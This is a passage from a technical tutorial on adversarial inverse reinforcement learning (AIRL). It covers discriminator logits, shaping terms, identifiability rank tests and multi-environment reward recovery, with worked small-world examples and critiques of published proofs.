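Since 1 − D = π / (exp f + π), the denominators cancel in the odds D/(1 − D), and the logit is f(s, a) − log π(a|s). Setting this equal to the optimal logit of the free-form discriminator gives

f(s, a) = log π_E(a|s) + log( d_E(s) / d_π(s) ).

The result no longer depends on the learner's action probabilities, but it still depends on how often the learner visits each state. The probability of a state-action pair is d_π(s)π(a|s), where d_π(s) is the learner's visit frequency for state s. AIRL includes only π in the discriminator, because d_π depends on the dynamics and usually has no formula. Whole trajectories avoid this problem because the action probabilities and the dynamics account for every state visited. AIRL therefore gives up independence from the learner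 to get a discriminator that trains well.

Once the learner matches the expert, their visit frequencies also match and the second term disappears. Then f = log π_E, which for a soft-optimal expert is the soft advantage. Fu and colleagues derive the same result from the optimum of the game, where D is 1/2 everywhere and exp f must therefore equal π_E. This argument requires no assumption about discounting or random dynamics, but it holds only if both the learner and the discriminator have converged.

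Before that, f is not a fixed reward. *f-IRL* (2020), which proposes a rival method, criticizes AIRL on this point, since f is a function of the current policy if the discriminator is optimal for that policy. (The paper's equation omits a logarithm.) Against the beginner in the two-state world, f is −0.255 for staying in B, −0.755 for either switch and −1.255 for staying in A. The correct values are −0.474 for both moves to B and −0.974 for both moves to A.

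With a small set of actions, the error is easy to detect and remove. The exponentials of f over the actions in a state should be the expert's action probabilities, so they should add up to one. When the discriminator is optimal but the learner is not, they add up to d_E(s)/d_π(s), which for the beginner is 1.245 in state B and 0.755 in state A. Subtracting the logarithm of this sum from every f in the state gives log π_E exactly.

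*Adversarial Soft Advantage Fitting* (Barde et al., 2020) builds this normalisation into the discriminator by replacing exp f with a second policy π̃, so that D compares two policies. Over whole trajectories, the optimal π̃ is the expert's policy whatever the learner does. The method can therefore copy π̃ into the learner after each round and skip reinforcement learning. It is competitive with standard adversarial imitation on a range of tasks. The single-step version assumes that expert and learner visit states equally often, which is false until imitation succeeds, but the resulting error can be small. Against the two-state beginner, the fitted π̃ moves to B with probability 0.643 from A and 0.612 from B, compared with 0.622 for the expert.

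A policy can replace exp f, which shows how little an unrestricted f adds. At convergence, f is just the myopic reward, the logarithm of the policy. Fu and colleagues showed the effect in random worlds with 16 states and four actions. When they let the reward depend on the action, AIRL recovered a shaped advantage, and a policy trained on it after the dynamics changed did only slightly better than random.

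### What the learner maximises

AIRL's learner receives the logit as its reward at each step. Its objective is the expected discounted sum of

f(s, a) − log π(a|s),

and since the average of −log π over actions is the entropy of the policy, this is the soft-optimal objective with f as the reward and an entropy weight of 1. Any shaped version of f would give the same policy. It is the discriminator's loss that singles out log π_E from all the rewards that fit the expert.

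In an idealised run in the two-state world, each round trains the discriminator to its optimum and then makes the learner soft-optimal for the resulting f. Against the beginner, the visitation term acts as an extra reward of 0.219 for being in B and −0.281 for being in A. This widens the gap between the states from 1 to 1.5, so the learner overshoots and moves to B with probability 0.679. The term then changes sign, and the next rounds give probabilities of 0.593, 0.637 and 0.615, approaching 0.622. Real training takes much smaller steps, but a snapshot of f can contain the same kind of error.

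Section 3 of the AIRL paper by Fu and colleagues gives the learner's reward with the wrong sign. The policy there is trained to maximise log(1 − D) − log D, which equals log π − f. In Finn and colleagues' paper, that expression is a loss for the generator to minimise, so the error was probably made in copying. The algorithm listing and appendix of the AIRL paper have the correct sign. Someone who implemented Section 3 literally would train the learner away from the expert. With f at its correct values, a beginner would receive 0.281 for moving to A and −0.219 for moving to B.

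The entropy term is also easy to lose. A widely used open-source Python library, imitation, trains the learner on f alone and leaves the entropy bonus to the reinforcement learning algorithm. The example in its documentation, imitation's *Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning (AIRL)*, sets that algorithm's entropy coefficient to zero. In theory, this prevents f from recovering the reward. Without the bonus, an agent mixes its actions only when it is indifferent between them, so the game can settle only on an f that makes the learner indifferent. In the two-state world, the learner then spends 0.818 of its time in B instead of 0.622, and f is a pure shaping term plus a constant, which is equivalent to rewarding both states equally.

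The problem may not show up in imitation scores. If the reward in B were 10, the expert would spend 99.3% of its time there and this learner practically all of it, yet f would still contain no preference for B. Real training stops well short of such an equilibrium, so f will usually lose only part of the reward. Still, anyone who wants the reward and not just the policy should include the entropy term with a weight of 1.

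### How close AIRL comes to maximum likelihood

Maximum-likelihood inference finds the reward that makes the demonstrations most probable. The gradient of the log-likelihood is the gradient of the total reward, averaged over the demonstrations, minus the same average over trajectories of the soft-optimal policy for the current reward. Fu and colleagues present AIRL as a way to follow this gradient without solving the soft Bellman equations at each step, but this holds only under restrictive conditions.

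Gleave and Toyer prove a match for undiscounted tasks with deterministic dynamics, provided that f is already the soft advantage of some reward and the learner is soft-optimal for that reward. In that case exp f equals π, so D is 1/2 everywhere. The gradient of log D is (1 − D)∇f and the gradient of log(1 − D) is −D∇f, so they become ½∇f and −½∇f. The discriminator's gradient is therefore half the difference between the average ∇f under the expert and under the learner. Along a trajectory, f = r + V(s') − V(s) sums to the total reward minus the value of the starting state. The expert and learner start in the same states, so the starting value cancels in the difference and only the reward term remains.

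With a discount factor, the sum leaves −(1 − γ)V(s) at every later state, and these terms do not cancel unless expert and learner visit the same states. The derivation also assumes that a trajectory's probability is proportional to the exponential of its discounted return, which is wrong for a discounting expert. Starting from A, the two-state expert goes to B then A with probability 0.235, and to A then B with the same probability. The discounted returns over these states are 0.5 and 0.25, so under the assumption the first route would be 1.28 times as likely as the second, given the same moves afterwards. Fu and colleagues derive AIRL without discounting, for simplicity, but Gleave and Toyer note that people routinely apply it to discounted tasks.

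The proviso about f is just as demanding. *f-IRL* identifies a problem in the original proof, which multiplies exp f by the learner's state frequencies and treats the product as the frequencies of the soft-optimal policy for f. The two are equal only at the global optimum, so until then AIRL may be following a biased objective. Gleave and Toyer also point out that f is not guaranteed to be a soft advantage at any point during training. They regard their theorem as a partial explanation of why AIRL often works, not as a proof that it converges.

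*A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (2019) gives a different account of AIRL. With an optimal discriminator, the learner's reward is log d_E(s)π_E(a|s) − log d_π(s)π(a|s). Maximising its average minimises the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the learner's distribution is from the expert's. Maximum likelihood minimises the forward version, which swaps the two distributions. *f-IRL* rejects this account because f would then change with the policy and could not be a reward. The objection is correct about f, but it does not refute the account of the learner, which can steadily approach the expert while the function it trains on keeps changing. This seems a fair description of AIRL.

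If training converges, the choice of divergence does not affect the final f, which is log π_E either way. The choice does matter when the learner cannot match the expert. Suppose a driver passes an obstacle on the left half the time and on the right the other half, while the learner's steering follows a bell curve with a single peak. The reverse divergence favours choosing one side, while the forward divergence favours spreading over both, including the obstacle between them. In both cases the learner's state visitation frequencies never match the expert's, so the visitation term stays in f however long training lasts.

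### Which quantity to save

Training yields four candidates for the reward. In AIRL's full form, f consists of a reward part g and a shaping part built from h.

| Quantity | Formula | Value once the learner matches the expert | Name in imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | exp f / (exp f + π) | 0.5 everywhere | none; the sigmoid of the logit |
| Logit | f − log π | 0 everywhere | `logits_expert_is_high` |
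| f | g + γh(s') − h(s) | the soft advantage | `reward_train` |
| g | the reward part of f | depends on the restrictions on g | `reward_test` |

D and the logit are useless for retraining, for the same reason as in GAIL. The logit contains the old learner's log-probabilities, and a new agent needs its own. It is easy to reuse the logit by mistake because the algorithm listing in the AIRL paper labels it "reward". The right procedure is to save f or g and let the new agent's training supply a new entropy term.

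The documentation for the imitation library describes `reward_train` as the reward that trains the learner during adversarial training and `reward_test` as the reward for training a policy afterwards. In the code, `reward_test` removes every wrapper around the reward network, including the one that adds the shaping term. If the user supplied a plain network without a shaping wrapper, `reward_test` returns the same f as `reward_train`, and this f may still include shaping. The code also requires the learner to have a stochastic policy, since it needs log π to compute the logit.

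With continuous actions, π is a probability density, so its value depends on the units. Measuring a one-dimensional action in centimetres instead of metres lowers both log π and f at convergence by log 100 (about 4.6) everywhere. Two runs that differ only in how they scale the actions therefore give rewards that differ by a constant, which can matter when episodes end.

### Swapping the effects of the actions

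Anyone who saves f must also choose its inputs, and the choice can matter even if it makes no difference in the original environment. In the two-state world, we can store the converged f by state and action, as f(s, a), or by state and next state, as f(s, s'). Each action leads to a different state, so the two versions agree on every step that the expert or the learner takes.

| Move in the original world | Stored as f(s, a) | Stored as f(s, s') | Value |
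|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | A, "switch" | A, B | −0.474 |
| A to A | A, "stay" | A, A | −0.974 |
| B to B | B, "stay" | B, B | −0.474 |
| B to A | B, "switch" | B, A | −0.974 |

If we swap the controls again and train a new soft-optimal agent on each version, the exponentials of the two available rewards are still 0.622 and 0.378 in both cases. These sum to one, so the new agent's policy is exp f.

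With f(s, a), the agent takes the same actions as the old expert and reaches B with probability 0.378, as a copied policy would. With f(s, s'), whichever action now leads to B gets the higher reward, so the agent reaches B with probability 0.622, as it would under the true reward.

The difference comes from the shaping term inside f, whose potential is the expert's soft value V. If f takes the next state as input, it uses V at the state the agent actually reaches, so the shaping term still cancels when the dynamics change. If f takes the action instead, it uses V at the state that action led to under the old dynamics, so the term no longer cancels.

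f(s, a) is the better choice when the expert's reward depends on the action itself. Suppose another expert's only reward is −1 for pressing "switch", whichever state it is in. It presses "stay" with probability 0.731, so it usually stays where it is. After the controls are swapped, it would still press "stay" with probability 0.731 but would now usually move, as f(s, a) predicts. f(s, s') instead penalizes moving, so it trains an agent that presses "switch" with probability 0.731 to stay in place. The demonstrations fit both versions, so choosing between them requires an assumption about what the expert's reward depends on.

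Another limit of storing f by next state is that f has learned values only for moves made during training. This was enough in the swapped world, where every move was already possible in the original one. If the new dynamics allow a move that nobody made during training, such as going through a door that used to be locked, f(s, s') is whatever the network happens to output.

The other limit is that when the dynamics are random, there may be no function of s and s' that equals the soft advantage, as Gleave and Toyer point out. Suppose one action leads from A to B nine times in ten, another does so once in ten, and the expert prefers one of them. Their advantages then differ, but f(A, B) is the same whichever action led to B.

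## Separating the reward from the shaping term

An f that takes the next state as input transfers correctly when the controls are swapped, but it has no reliable value for a move that nobody made during training. AIRL's full form removes this limit by building f from functions of single states:

f(s, s') = g(s) + γh(s') − h(s)

Both g and h map a single state to a number. The aim is for g to become the expert's reward and h the expert's soft value V, which then serves as the potential of a shaping term. If this works, the user can discard h and train new agents on g. Unlike f, g has a value for every state the expert or the learner visited, no matter how the new environment connects those states.

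### The training loop

The loop that Fu and colleagues give has the same outline as GAIL's. The difference lies in what the discriminator contains.

1. Collect the expert's transitions (s, a, s'), and start with an untrained policy π and untrained g and h.
2. Run π in the environment and record the learner's transitions.
3. For every transition in both sets, compute f(s, s') and log π(a|s). For the expert's transitions, this means finding how likely the learner would have been to take the expert's action. The discriminator's logit is f − log π.
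4. Adjust g and h by gradient descent on the classification loss, while holding π fixed.
5. Recompute the logit with the new g and h, and use it as the reward for a few steps of any reinforcement learning algorithm that updates π.
6. Return to step 2 until the learner behaves like the expert, then save g.

Step 4 raises f on the expert's transitions and lowers it on the learner's. Raising f for a move from s to s' raises g(s), lowers h(s), and raises h(s') by γ times as much. The changes to g(s) and h(s) affect every action in s equally, so only h(s') can account for a preference between two actions. The loop therefore learns h from the expert's choices within each state, and g fits what remains.

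Fu and colleagues warn that the reward at the end of training can be hard to optimise from scratch, because it has adapted to the latest policy and lost the signal it gave to earlier ones. To reduce this, they kept the learner's transitions from the previous 20 rounds in the discriminator's training data. The π in the discriminator then no longer exactly matches the policies that produced the data, but the mismatch shrinks as training converges. In their continuous-control tasks, they also made g a linear function and h a small neural network, which limits the rewards that g can represent.

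### Why g can recover the reward

Suppose that the true reward r depends on the state alone, that the dynamics are deterministic, and that training has reached the global optimum. Then f equals the expert's soft advantage, so for every possible move from s to s'

g(s) + γh(s') − h(s) = r(s) + γV(s') − V(s).

If one action in state s leads to u and another leads to v, subtracting the equation for the second move from the equation for the first cancels everything that depends on s. This leaves γ[h(u) − h(v)] = γ[V(u) − V(v)], so if γ is not zero, h − V has the same value at u and at v.

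Fu and colleagues call two such states linked, because they share a predecessor. They extend the term to chains: if u is linked to v and v to w, then u is linked to w. Dynamics that link all states in this way satisfy their decomposability condition. In that case h − V must have the same value everywhere. Call it k₂, and put h = V + k₂ back into the equation:

g(s) = r(s) + k₂ − γk₂ = r(s) + (1 − γ)k₂

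So g = r + k₁ and h = V + k₂, with k₁ = (1 − γ)k₂. Only one constant is free, and demonstrations can never determine it. Gleave and Toyer prove the same theorem, but a sign error in their proof would give k₁ = (1 + γ)k₂. The error does not affect the theorem, which says only that k₁ and k₂ are constants.

Kang says the result requires a state-only reward, deterministic dynamics, links and data that cover all the states, and an exact optimum of the game. He argues that the shaping ambiguity returns if any of these is missing. An exact optimum is harder to guarantee than data coverage, which is easier to achieve than it sounds because a soft-optimal expert eventually visits every state it can reach.

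Fu and colleagues also state a converse that is false as stated: a reward that gives the right policy under all dynamics must depend on the state alone. By the theorem of Ng, Harada and Russell, r(s) + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) also gives the right policy under all dynamics, provided that s' is the state the agent actually reaches. The counterexample in Fu and colleagues' proof covers only a reward that attaches the shaping term to actions. Under the theorem's conditions, the whole of f would therefore also transfer to new dynamics. However, g has the advantage of not containing the old value function, so it remains correct if the new agent has a different discount factor, whereas the shaping term in f would no longer cancel.

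### Solving the two-state world

The two-state world meets all the conditions on the environment. From state A the agent can reach both A and B, so the two states are linked. With γ = 0.5 and the soft advantages found earlier, the four equations are:

| Move | Equation |
|---|---|
| A to A | g(A) − 0.5h(A) = −0.974 |
| A to B | g(A) + 0.5h(B) − h(A) = −0.474 |
| B to B | g(B) − 0.5h(B) = −0.474 |
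| B to A | g(B) + 0.5h(A) − h(B) = −0.974 |

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives h(B) − h(A) = 1. The last two equations give the same difference, which confirms that a state-only reward fits this expert. The first and third equations then give g(B) − g(A) = 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 1, the true gap between the rewards.

Training still doesn't determine the overall level of g and h. If it ends with h(A) = 0, then g(A) = −0.974 and g(B) = 0.026. In this case h is 1.948 below its true value everywhere, and g is 0.974 below its true value, which is (1 − 0.5) × 1.948. A new agent trained on this g in the swapped world goes to B with probability 0.622, as it should.

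The γ in f must match the expert's. If the user sets it to γ', the same subtraction gives h = (γ/γ')V plus a constant, so g = r + (γ/γ' − 1)V plus a constant. In the two-state world this only rescales the reward, as before, because V differs between the states in proportion to r. In a larger world, V is also higher in states that are close to a reward but have none themselves, so a wrong discount factor mixes some of the old shaping into g.

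### A ring that hides part of the reward

Suppose four states, numbered 0 to 3, form a ring, and the only actions are to move one place left or right. Both actions lead from even states to odd states and from odd states to even states. States 1 and 3 are therefore linked, and so are 0 and 2, but no chain of shared predecessors joins an even state to an odd one.

The proof now shows only that h − V is constant on the even states and constant on the odd states, and the two constants may differ. If the potential Φ is 1 on even states and 0 on odd states, and γ = 0.5, then the shaping term γΦ(s') − Φ(s) is −1 for every move from an even state and +0.5 for every move from an odd state. This term depends only on the current state, so g can absorb it, and adding it to the reward does not change how an expert on the ring behaves.

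Suppose the true reward is 1 in state 0 and 0 elsewhere. The table compares this reward with the one that AIRL could equally well return. The last two columns show what happens when a new soft-optimal agent has a third action, "stay".

| State | True reward | Alternative reward | Chance of staying, true reward | Chance of staying, alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.455 | 0.301 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.280 | 0.426 |
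| 2 | 0 | −1 | 0.311 | 0.196 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.280 | 0.426 |

The agent with the alternative reward spends 29% of its time in state 0, compared with 39% under the true reward. Without the entropy bonus, an agent maximising the alternative reward would settle in state 1 or 3, and would leave state 0 if placed there. On the old ring, an agent could not stay in any state, so each gain of 0.5 was cancelled by a loss of 1 on the next step, which was discounted to 0.5.

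The ambiguity does no harm in a new environment if every move still alternates between even and odd states and the discount factor stays the same. It would have disappeared if the expert had been able to stay in the same state, because state 0 would then have led to states 0, 1 and 3, linking the even states to the odd ones.

Gleave and Toyer describe the same problem on a grid where every action moves the agent to a neighbouring square. If we colour the grid like a chessboard, every move takes the agent to a square of the other colour. Adding a "stay" action again solves the problem, and so does leaving the agent where it is when it walks into a wall, as many grid worlds do. It is less clear whether larger environments satisfy the condition. Fu and colleagues write that all the environments in their experiments do, but Gleave and Toyer could not determine whether standard robot-simulation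 tasks or Atari games do.

The condition can also fail without alternating colours. Cao and colleagues show that it fails whenever there are two sets of states such that the agent is in one set now exactly when it will be in the other on the next step, unless both sets contain every state. For example, suppose a lift always opens onto the same landing, which has no other entrance. With γ = 0.5, adding 0.5 to the reward in the lift and subtracting 1 on the landing doesn't change anyone's behaviour. Demonstrations therefore can't show which of the two places the expert likes, which matters if a later building has stairs to the landing.

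### When actions have random outcomes

Fu and colleagues call two states linked if some state can reach both in one step with positive probability. This definition is too weak when the dynamics are random. Suppose each move on the ring fails one time in ten and leaves the agent in place. State 0 can now reach states 0, 1 and 3 in one step, and the other states behave the same way, so all four count as linked. But both actions are equally likely to fail, so we still can't learn from the expert's choices how the rewards of even states compare with those of odd ones. Adding −0.95 to the rewards of the even states and +0.45 to those of the odd states leaves the expert's behaviour unchanged.

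The gap in Fu and colleagues' general proof is in the subtraction step. When outcomes are random, subtracting the equations for two actions shows only that the average of h − V over the next states is the same for both. The proof concludes that h − V must be equal at all the possible next states, which follows only if each action has a single outcome. Cao and colleagues give a more extreme counterexample, a world with one action that can lead to any state. All the states are linked, but the agent has no choices, so we can't learn anything about its reward by watching it.

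The correct test uses the averages directly. For each action a, let T(a) be the matrix whose row for state s lists the probabilities of the next states. Stacking the differences T(a) − T(a₀) vertically, for a fixed reference action a₀ and every other action a, gives one matrix. Given the demonstrations, h − V can be any function that this matrix maps to zero. Each row sums to zero, so constant functions always qualify and the rank is at most |S| − 1, where |S| is the number of states. If the rank equals |S| − 1, only constant functions qualify, and the demonstrations determine a state-only reward up to a constant.

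Cao and colleagues prove that this condition is necessary as well as sufficient. Suppose the matrix sends some non-constant function e to zero. Then adding e(s) − γE[e(s')] to the reward leaves the policy unchanged. The added reward is at least (1 − γ)M where e takes its highest value M, and at most (1 − γ)m where e takes its lowest value m, so it isn't constant and the reward isn't identified. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) restates the condition in terms of rank, which makes it easy to check.

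On the original ring, the differences between "right" and "left" are:

| From state | To 0 | To 1 | To 2 | To 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The bottom two rows are the top two with their signs reversed, so the matrix has rank 2, but identification requires rank 3. If moves fail one time in ten, every entry is multiplied by 0.9 and the rank is still 2. A "stay" action adds rows such as (1, 0, 0, −1), which raises the rank to 3.

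The rank test agrees with the decomposability condition when the dynamics are deterministic. Cao and colleagues show that the two also agree under random dynamics if every state has as many actions with linearly independent effects as it has possible next states. Few large environments with random dynamics meet this condition. With only two actions, each state supplies a single row, so all but one of the rows must be independent for the test to pass.

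An environment always fails the test if it contains something the agent can't influence, such as the weather, or a share price in a model where the agent trades too little to affect it. Any function of tomorrow's weather has the same average whichever action the agent takes, so the stacked matrix sends it to zero. We therefore can't learn from demonstrations how much the expert likes sunshine for its own sake, although we can learn whether it prefers to be outdoors when the sun shines. Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of experts is enough to identify the full reward when such a variable is present. For most uses this is harmless, because a new agent can't change the weather either.

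A matrix can also pass the test by a narrow margin. Suppose moves to the right on the ring fail 20% of the time and moves to the left fail 10% of the time. The rank is now 3, but the comparison between even and odd states depends only on the small difference in failure rates. The singular values of the matrix, which measure how strongly it responds to different patterns in h, are 1.70, 1.70, 0.2 and 0, and the 0.2 belongs to the pattern that separates even from odd states. Errors in the estimated log-probabilities can therefore become ten times as large in that part of h, compared with 1.2 times in the others. Rolland and colleagues warn that small errors in estimated dynamics can also change the rank, so with estimated matrices the smallest non-zero singular value is more informative than the rank.

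Even when the rank test shows that the demonstrations and the dynamics together determine the reward, AIRL may not find it, because under random dynamics f(s, s') may be unable to match the soft advantage. Suppose that in the two-state world each action has the opposite of its usual effect one time in ten. The rank is 1, as required, and the expert heads for B with probability 0.599. No g and h can fit both deliberate and accidental arrivals in B, so the fitted discriminator has too small a difference between the states. With undiscounted frequencies, the game settles where g(B) − g(A) is about 0.72 instead of 1, and the learner heads for B with probability 0.57. AIRL still recovers the preference for B here, but understates its strength. Fu and colleagues report that AIRL with a state-only g recovered the true reward in their random 16-state worlds, so the bias need not be severe.

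### A rank test that averages over the policy

The dynamics of a real environment are usually unknown, so any test on the transition matrices is hard to apply. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, claim that this is not a problem because the condition that matters holds almost automatically. They claim that AIRL recovers a state-only reward up to a constant if and only if P − I has rank |S| − 1, where the matrix P gives the probability of each next state under the expert's policy, averaged over its actions, and I is the identity matrix.

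The ring is a counterexample. A soft-optimal expert there sometimes moves left and sometimes right, so P − I has rank 3 and passes the test. But the stacked differences have rank 2, and the shift between even and odd states still cannot be detected.

The mistake is in the averaging. If the recovered reward differs from the true one by b(s), some potential Φ must satisfy

b(s) = γE[Φ(s') | s, a] − Φ(s)

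for every action a. The requirement that every action give the same b(s) is what restricts Φ. Zhang and colleagues average the equation over the expert's actions, which leaves one equation per state, b = (γP − I)Φ. Any Φ satisfies this for some b, so nothing restricts Φ any longer. Their proof goes on to study the case b = 0 as γ approaches 1, and finds that Φ must then be constant. But b = 0 means that the recovered reward is already correct, which is what they set out to prove.

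The rank of P − I equals |S| minus the number of separate regions that the expert, once inside, never leaves. It therefore measures whether the expert eventually reaches the same region from every starting point, which has little to do with whether its reward can be inferred from its choices.

The test also rejects some environments where the reward is identifiable. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier paper by Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), gives an example with three states in a row. The agent stays forever in either end state, and from the middle it moves left, stays or moves right with probability one third each. P − I has rank 1, so the paper concludes that AIRL can't recover the reward. But if each of these three outcomes results from a separate deterministic action, the expert's choices in the middle state show how the values of all three states differ.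 The stacked differences then have full rank, which is 2, and the demonstrations determine the reward up to a constant.

To argue that their condition holds in practice, Zhang and colleagues treat the unknown P as random, drawing each row from a flat Dirichlet distribution so that every set of next-state probabilities is equally likely. They prove that, as the number of states grows, one singular value of P − I is zero and the rest lie within roughly |S|^(−1/4) of 1, so the rank is |S| − 1 with high probability. The result still holds if obstacles rule out many transitions from a few states. Simulations with 900 and 2,500 states are consistent with this, although the singular values move away from 1 as the obstacles get wider.

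The mathematics assumes that the agent can move from almost any state to any other in a single step. In a maze with 900 squares, an agent can reach perhaps five squares next, so nearly every row of the transition matrix P is mostly zeros. The allowance for a few obstacles doesn't cover that many zeros.

Even in the random world, the stacked differences have much smaller singular values than P − I. When the two actions' rows are drawn independently, the differences have rank |S| − 1 with probability 1, so the conclusion that the reward is identifiable happens to be correct. But each action scatters the agent over the whole environment, so the two actions have almost the same effect. The largest singular value of the differences is about 2√2/√|S|, or 0.09 with 900 states, and the smallest non-zero one is far smaller. An observer would therefore need extremely accurate estimates of the expert's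 policy to recover the reward. The singular values near 1, which Zhang and colleagues take as a sign of robustness, come mainly from subtracting the identity matrix.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that AIRL's framework is sound and that poor transfer comes from the choice of reinforcement learning algorithm. Their theorem does not support this, so their advice on algorithms depends on their experiments.

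### Rewards that depend on the action

All of this assumes that the expert cares only about which state it is in, and so prefers one action to another only because of where the actions lead. If the expert also cares about the action itself, such as the effort it takes, a state-only g may be unable to reproduce its behaviour, even combined with h.

The earlier expert, whose only reward is −1 for pressing "switch" in the two-state world, presses it with probability 0.269 in both states. Explaining this in state A, where switching leads to B, requires h(B) to be 2 lower than h(A), but explaining it in state B, where switching leads to A, requires h(B) to be 2 higher. These opposite requirements balance, so training settles with h and g each the same in both states, and the learner presses each button half the time. The discriminator then outputs 0.5 for every transition, exactly as it would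 after perfect imitation. How often they press "switch" would easily distinguish the expert from the learner, but g and h give the discriminator no way to use this difference.

Comparing the learner's action probabilities with the expert's does reveal the failure. *Identification Boundary*, a documentation page for the econirl software package, recommends this comparison. In the package's test case with action-dependent rewards, AIRL failed all eight numerical checks. Its policy differed from the correct one by 0.40 in total variation, the largest gap between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of actions. The page advises against training longer to fix this, because the limitation is in the form of g.

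Cao and colleagues provide a way to detect the problem from the expert's policy before any adversarial training. A state-only reward can explain the policy only if some function v satisfies

log π(a|s) − log π(a₀|s) = γ( E[v(s') | s, a] − E[v(s') | s, a₀] )

for every state and action. There are usually more equations than unknowns, so a policy that comes from an action-dependent reward will generally violate some of them. For the expert that dislikes switching, the equation for state A gives v(B) − v(A) = −2 and the one for state B gives +2, so no state-only reward fits.

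If g also depends on the action, the discriminator can match any expert, but the split between g and h no longer identifies the reward. When the dynamics are deterministic, every h has a g(s, a) that reproduces the expert's policy exactly. This g is the reward that Cao and colleagues' formula gives with h in place of v, and depending on h, it may be the myopic reward log π_E or the true reward. The classification loss is the same in both cases, so the h that training returns depends on details such as the networks' initial weights and learning rates.

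When no state-only reward fits exactly, Cao and colleagues suggest computing the reward from the least-squares solution v to the equations. For the expert that dislikes switching, the compromise between −2 and +2 is v(A) = v(B). The resulting reward is 1 lower for "switch" than for "stay" in both states, which is correct only because the true values of the two states happen to be equal. In general, the method returns the reward that depends least on the action in the least-squares sense, and the expert's reward may depend more on the action.

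Rawat and Rust point out that AIRL's assumptions rarely hold in economics, where the benefit or cost of a decision usually depends on the decision itself. A firm that replaces a machine pays for the replacement, whatever state the machine was in. Identifying such a reward requires information beyond the demonstrations, and economists usually supply it by assuming they know the reward for one action in every state.

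## Using several environments or known reward values to remove the ambiguity

Demonstrations from one environment do not determine the state values when the reward may depend on the action or when the dynamics fail the rank test. An observer can get the missing information by watching the same expert in a second environment, where the same reward produces different values, or by using outside knowledge of some of the rewards.

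### The same expert under different dynamics

Suppose an expert with reward r(s, a) acts in one environment with discount factor γ₁ and in another with γ₂. Call its policies π₁ and π₂ and its soft values v₁ and v₂, and let E₁ and E₂ average over the next state under each set of dynamics. The formula that gives a reward from a policy and a value function holds in both environments, and the reward is the same:

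r(s, a) = log π₁(a|s) + v₁(s) − γ₁E₁[v₁(s')] = log π₂(a|s) + v₂(s) − γ₂E₂[v₂(s')]

Rearranging the second equality gives an equation without r:

v₁(s) − γ₁E₁[v₁(s')] − v₂(s) + γ₂E₂[v₂(s')] = log π₂(a|s) − log π₁(a|s)

Each state-action pair gives one such linear equation. The demonstrations determine the right-hand side, and the unknowns are the 2|S| values in v₁ and v₂. Solving for v₁ and substituting it into the formula gives the reward.

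Suppose the second environment is the two-state world with its controls swapped. Under any reward that fits the expert's original behaviour, the expert would go to B after the swap with probability 1/(1 + exp(0.5 − d)), where d = v(B) − v(A) can be any number. The expert actually goes to B with probability 0.622, so d must be 1. The four equations of the linear system reduce to d₁ + d₂ = 2 and d₁ − 3d₂ = −2, which also give d = 1 in both environments, and the formula then returns the true reward up to a constant.

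This also works for the expert whose only reward is −1 for pressing "switch", a reward that AIRL with a state-only g could not represent. That expert presses "stay" with probability 0.731 under both sets of controls, so every right-hand side is zero and only constant values solve the system. The reward is therefore log π plus a constant, and the reward for "switch" is 1 less than the reward for "stay".

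Cao and colleagues proved that two environments identify the reward up to a constant if the solutions to the equations differ only by constants. Rolland and colleagues turned this into a rank test. For each action a, the test places the matrix I − γ₁T₁(a) beside I − γ₂T₂(a), where T₁(a) and T₂(a) contain the next-state probabilities, then stacks the results for all actions. Constants always solve the system, so the rank can be at most 2|S| − 1. Two experts determine the reward up to a constant exactly when the rank reaches that number. The two-state world meets this condition, with a rank of 3. Rolland and colleagues found the required rank of 35 in all 100 random trials with 18 states and five actions. A grid of 100 squares also passed the test when moves went astray at different rates in the two environments.

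Using the same equations, one could extend AIRL to two environments with deterministic dynamics. The two discriminators would share one reward term g(s, a), because the reward is the same in both environments, but each would need its own h, because the values differ.

Instead of changing the dynamics, one can observe experts who share a reward but discount the future differently. Suppose two solutions of the system differ by w₁ in the first value function and by w₂ in the second. With the same dynamics, every action must satisfy

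w₁(s) − w₂(s) = E[γ₁w₁(s') − γ₂w₂(s')].

If the dynamics pass the single-environment rank test, only a constant function has the same average after every action, so γ₁w₁ − γ₂w₂ equals some constant c. The equation then gives w₁ − w₂ = c. Because the discount factors differ, both equalities can hold only if w₁ and w₂ are constant. Rolland and colleagues also prove the converse. Two discount factors therefore reveal an action-dependent reward in exactly the environments where one expert would reveal a state-only reward. They don't help on the four-state ring, where a bonus for being in an even state doesn't affect the agent's choices under any discount factor.

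### Variables the expert cannot influence

More environments don't help identify rewards for variables the agent can't influence, such as the weather. If w(s) is the discounted sum of weather bonuses the agent expects from state s onward, the present bonus is w(s) − γE[w(s')] whichever action it takes. The bonus is therefore a shaping term in every environment, even if the weather follows different patterns in each, so demonstrations from any number of experts can't reveal it.

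A user with a particular new environment in mind may not need the full reward. Rolland and colleagues show that every reward consistent with two experts gives the optimal policy in a third environment if and only if a third expert there would add no information. Adding the third environment's equations to the stacked matrix brings in |S| new unknowns, and the condition holds exactly when the rank also rises by |S|. A larger rise means the new equations also constrain the values from the first two environments.

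One experiment used a grid where wind pushes the agent in a random direction. Adding experts, each with a different distribution of wind, narrowed down the reward until there were four, after which more experts didn't help. Four experts never fully identified the reward, but policies trained on the recovered reward were optimal under new wind distributions. In a model of a firm that chooses how much to invest while its productivity fluctuates, two experts gave a rank of 552, short of the 799 needed for identification. The transfer test still passed for a third environment with far more volatile productivity.

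Assumptions about the form of the reward can remove the remaining ambiguity, but only if they are true of the expert. In the investment model, Rolland and colleagues assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known quantities: sales, existing capital and new investment. The two experts were then enough to determine all three weights exactly, with no free constant, because no combination of the three quantities is the same in every state. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead uses sparsity or low rank to choose among the rewards that fit the demonstrations.

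### Why near-failure matters

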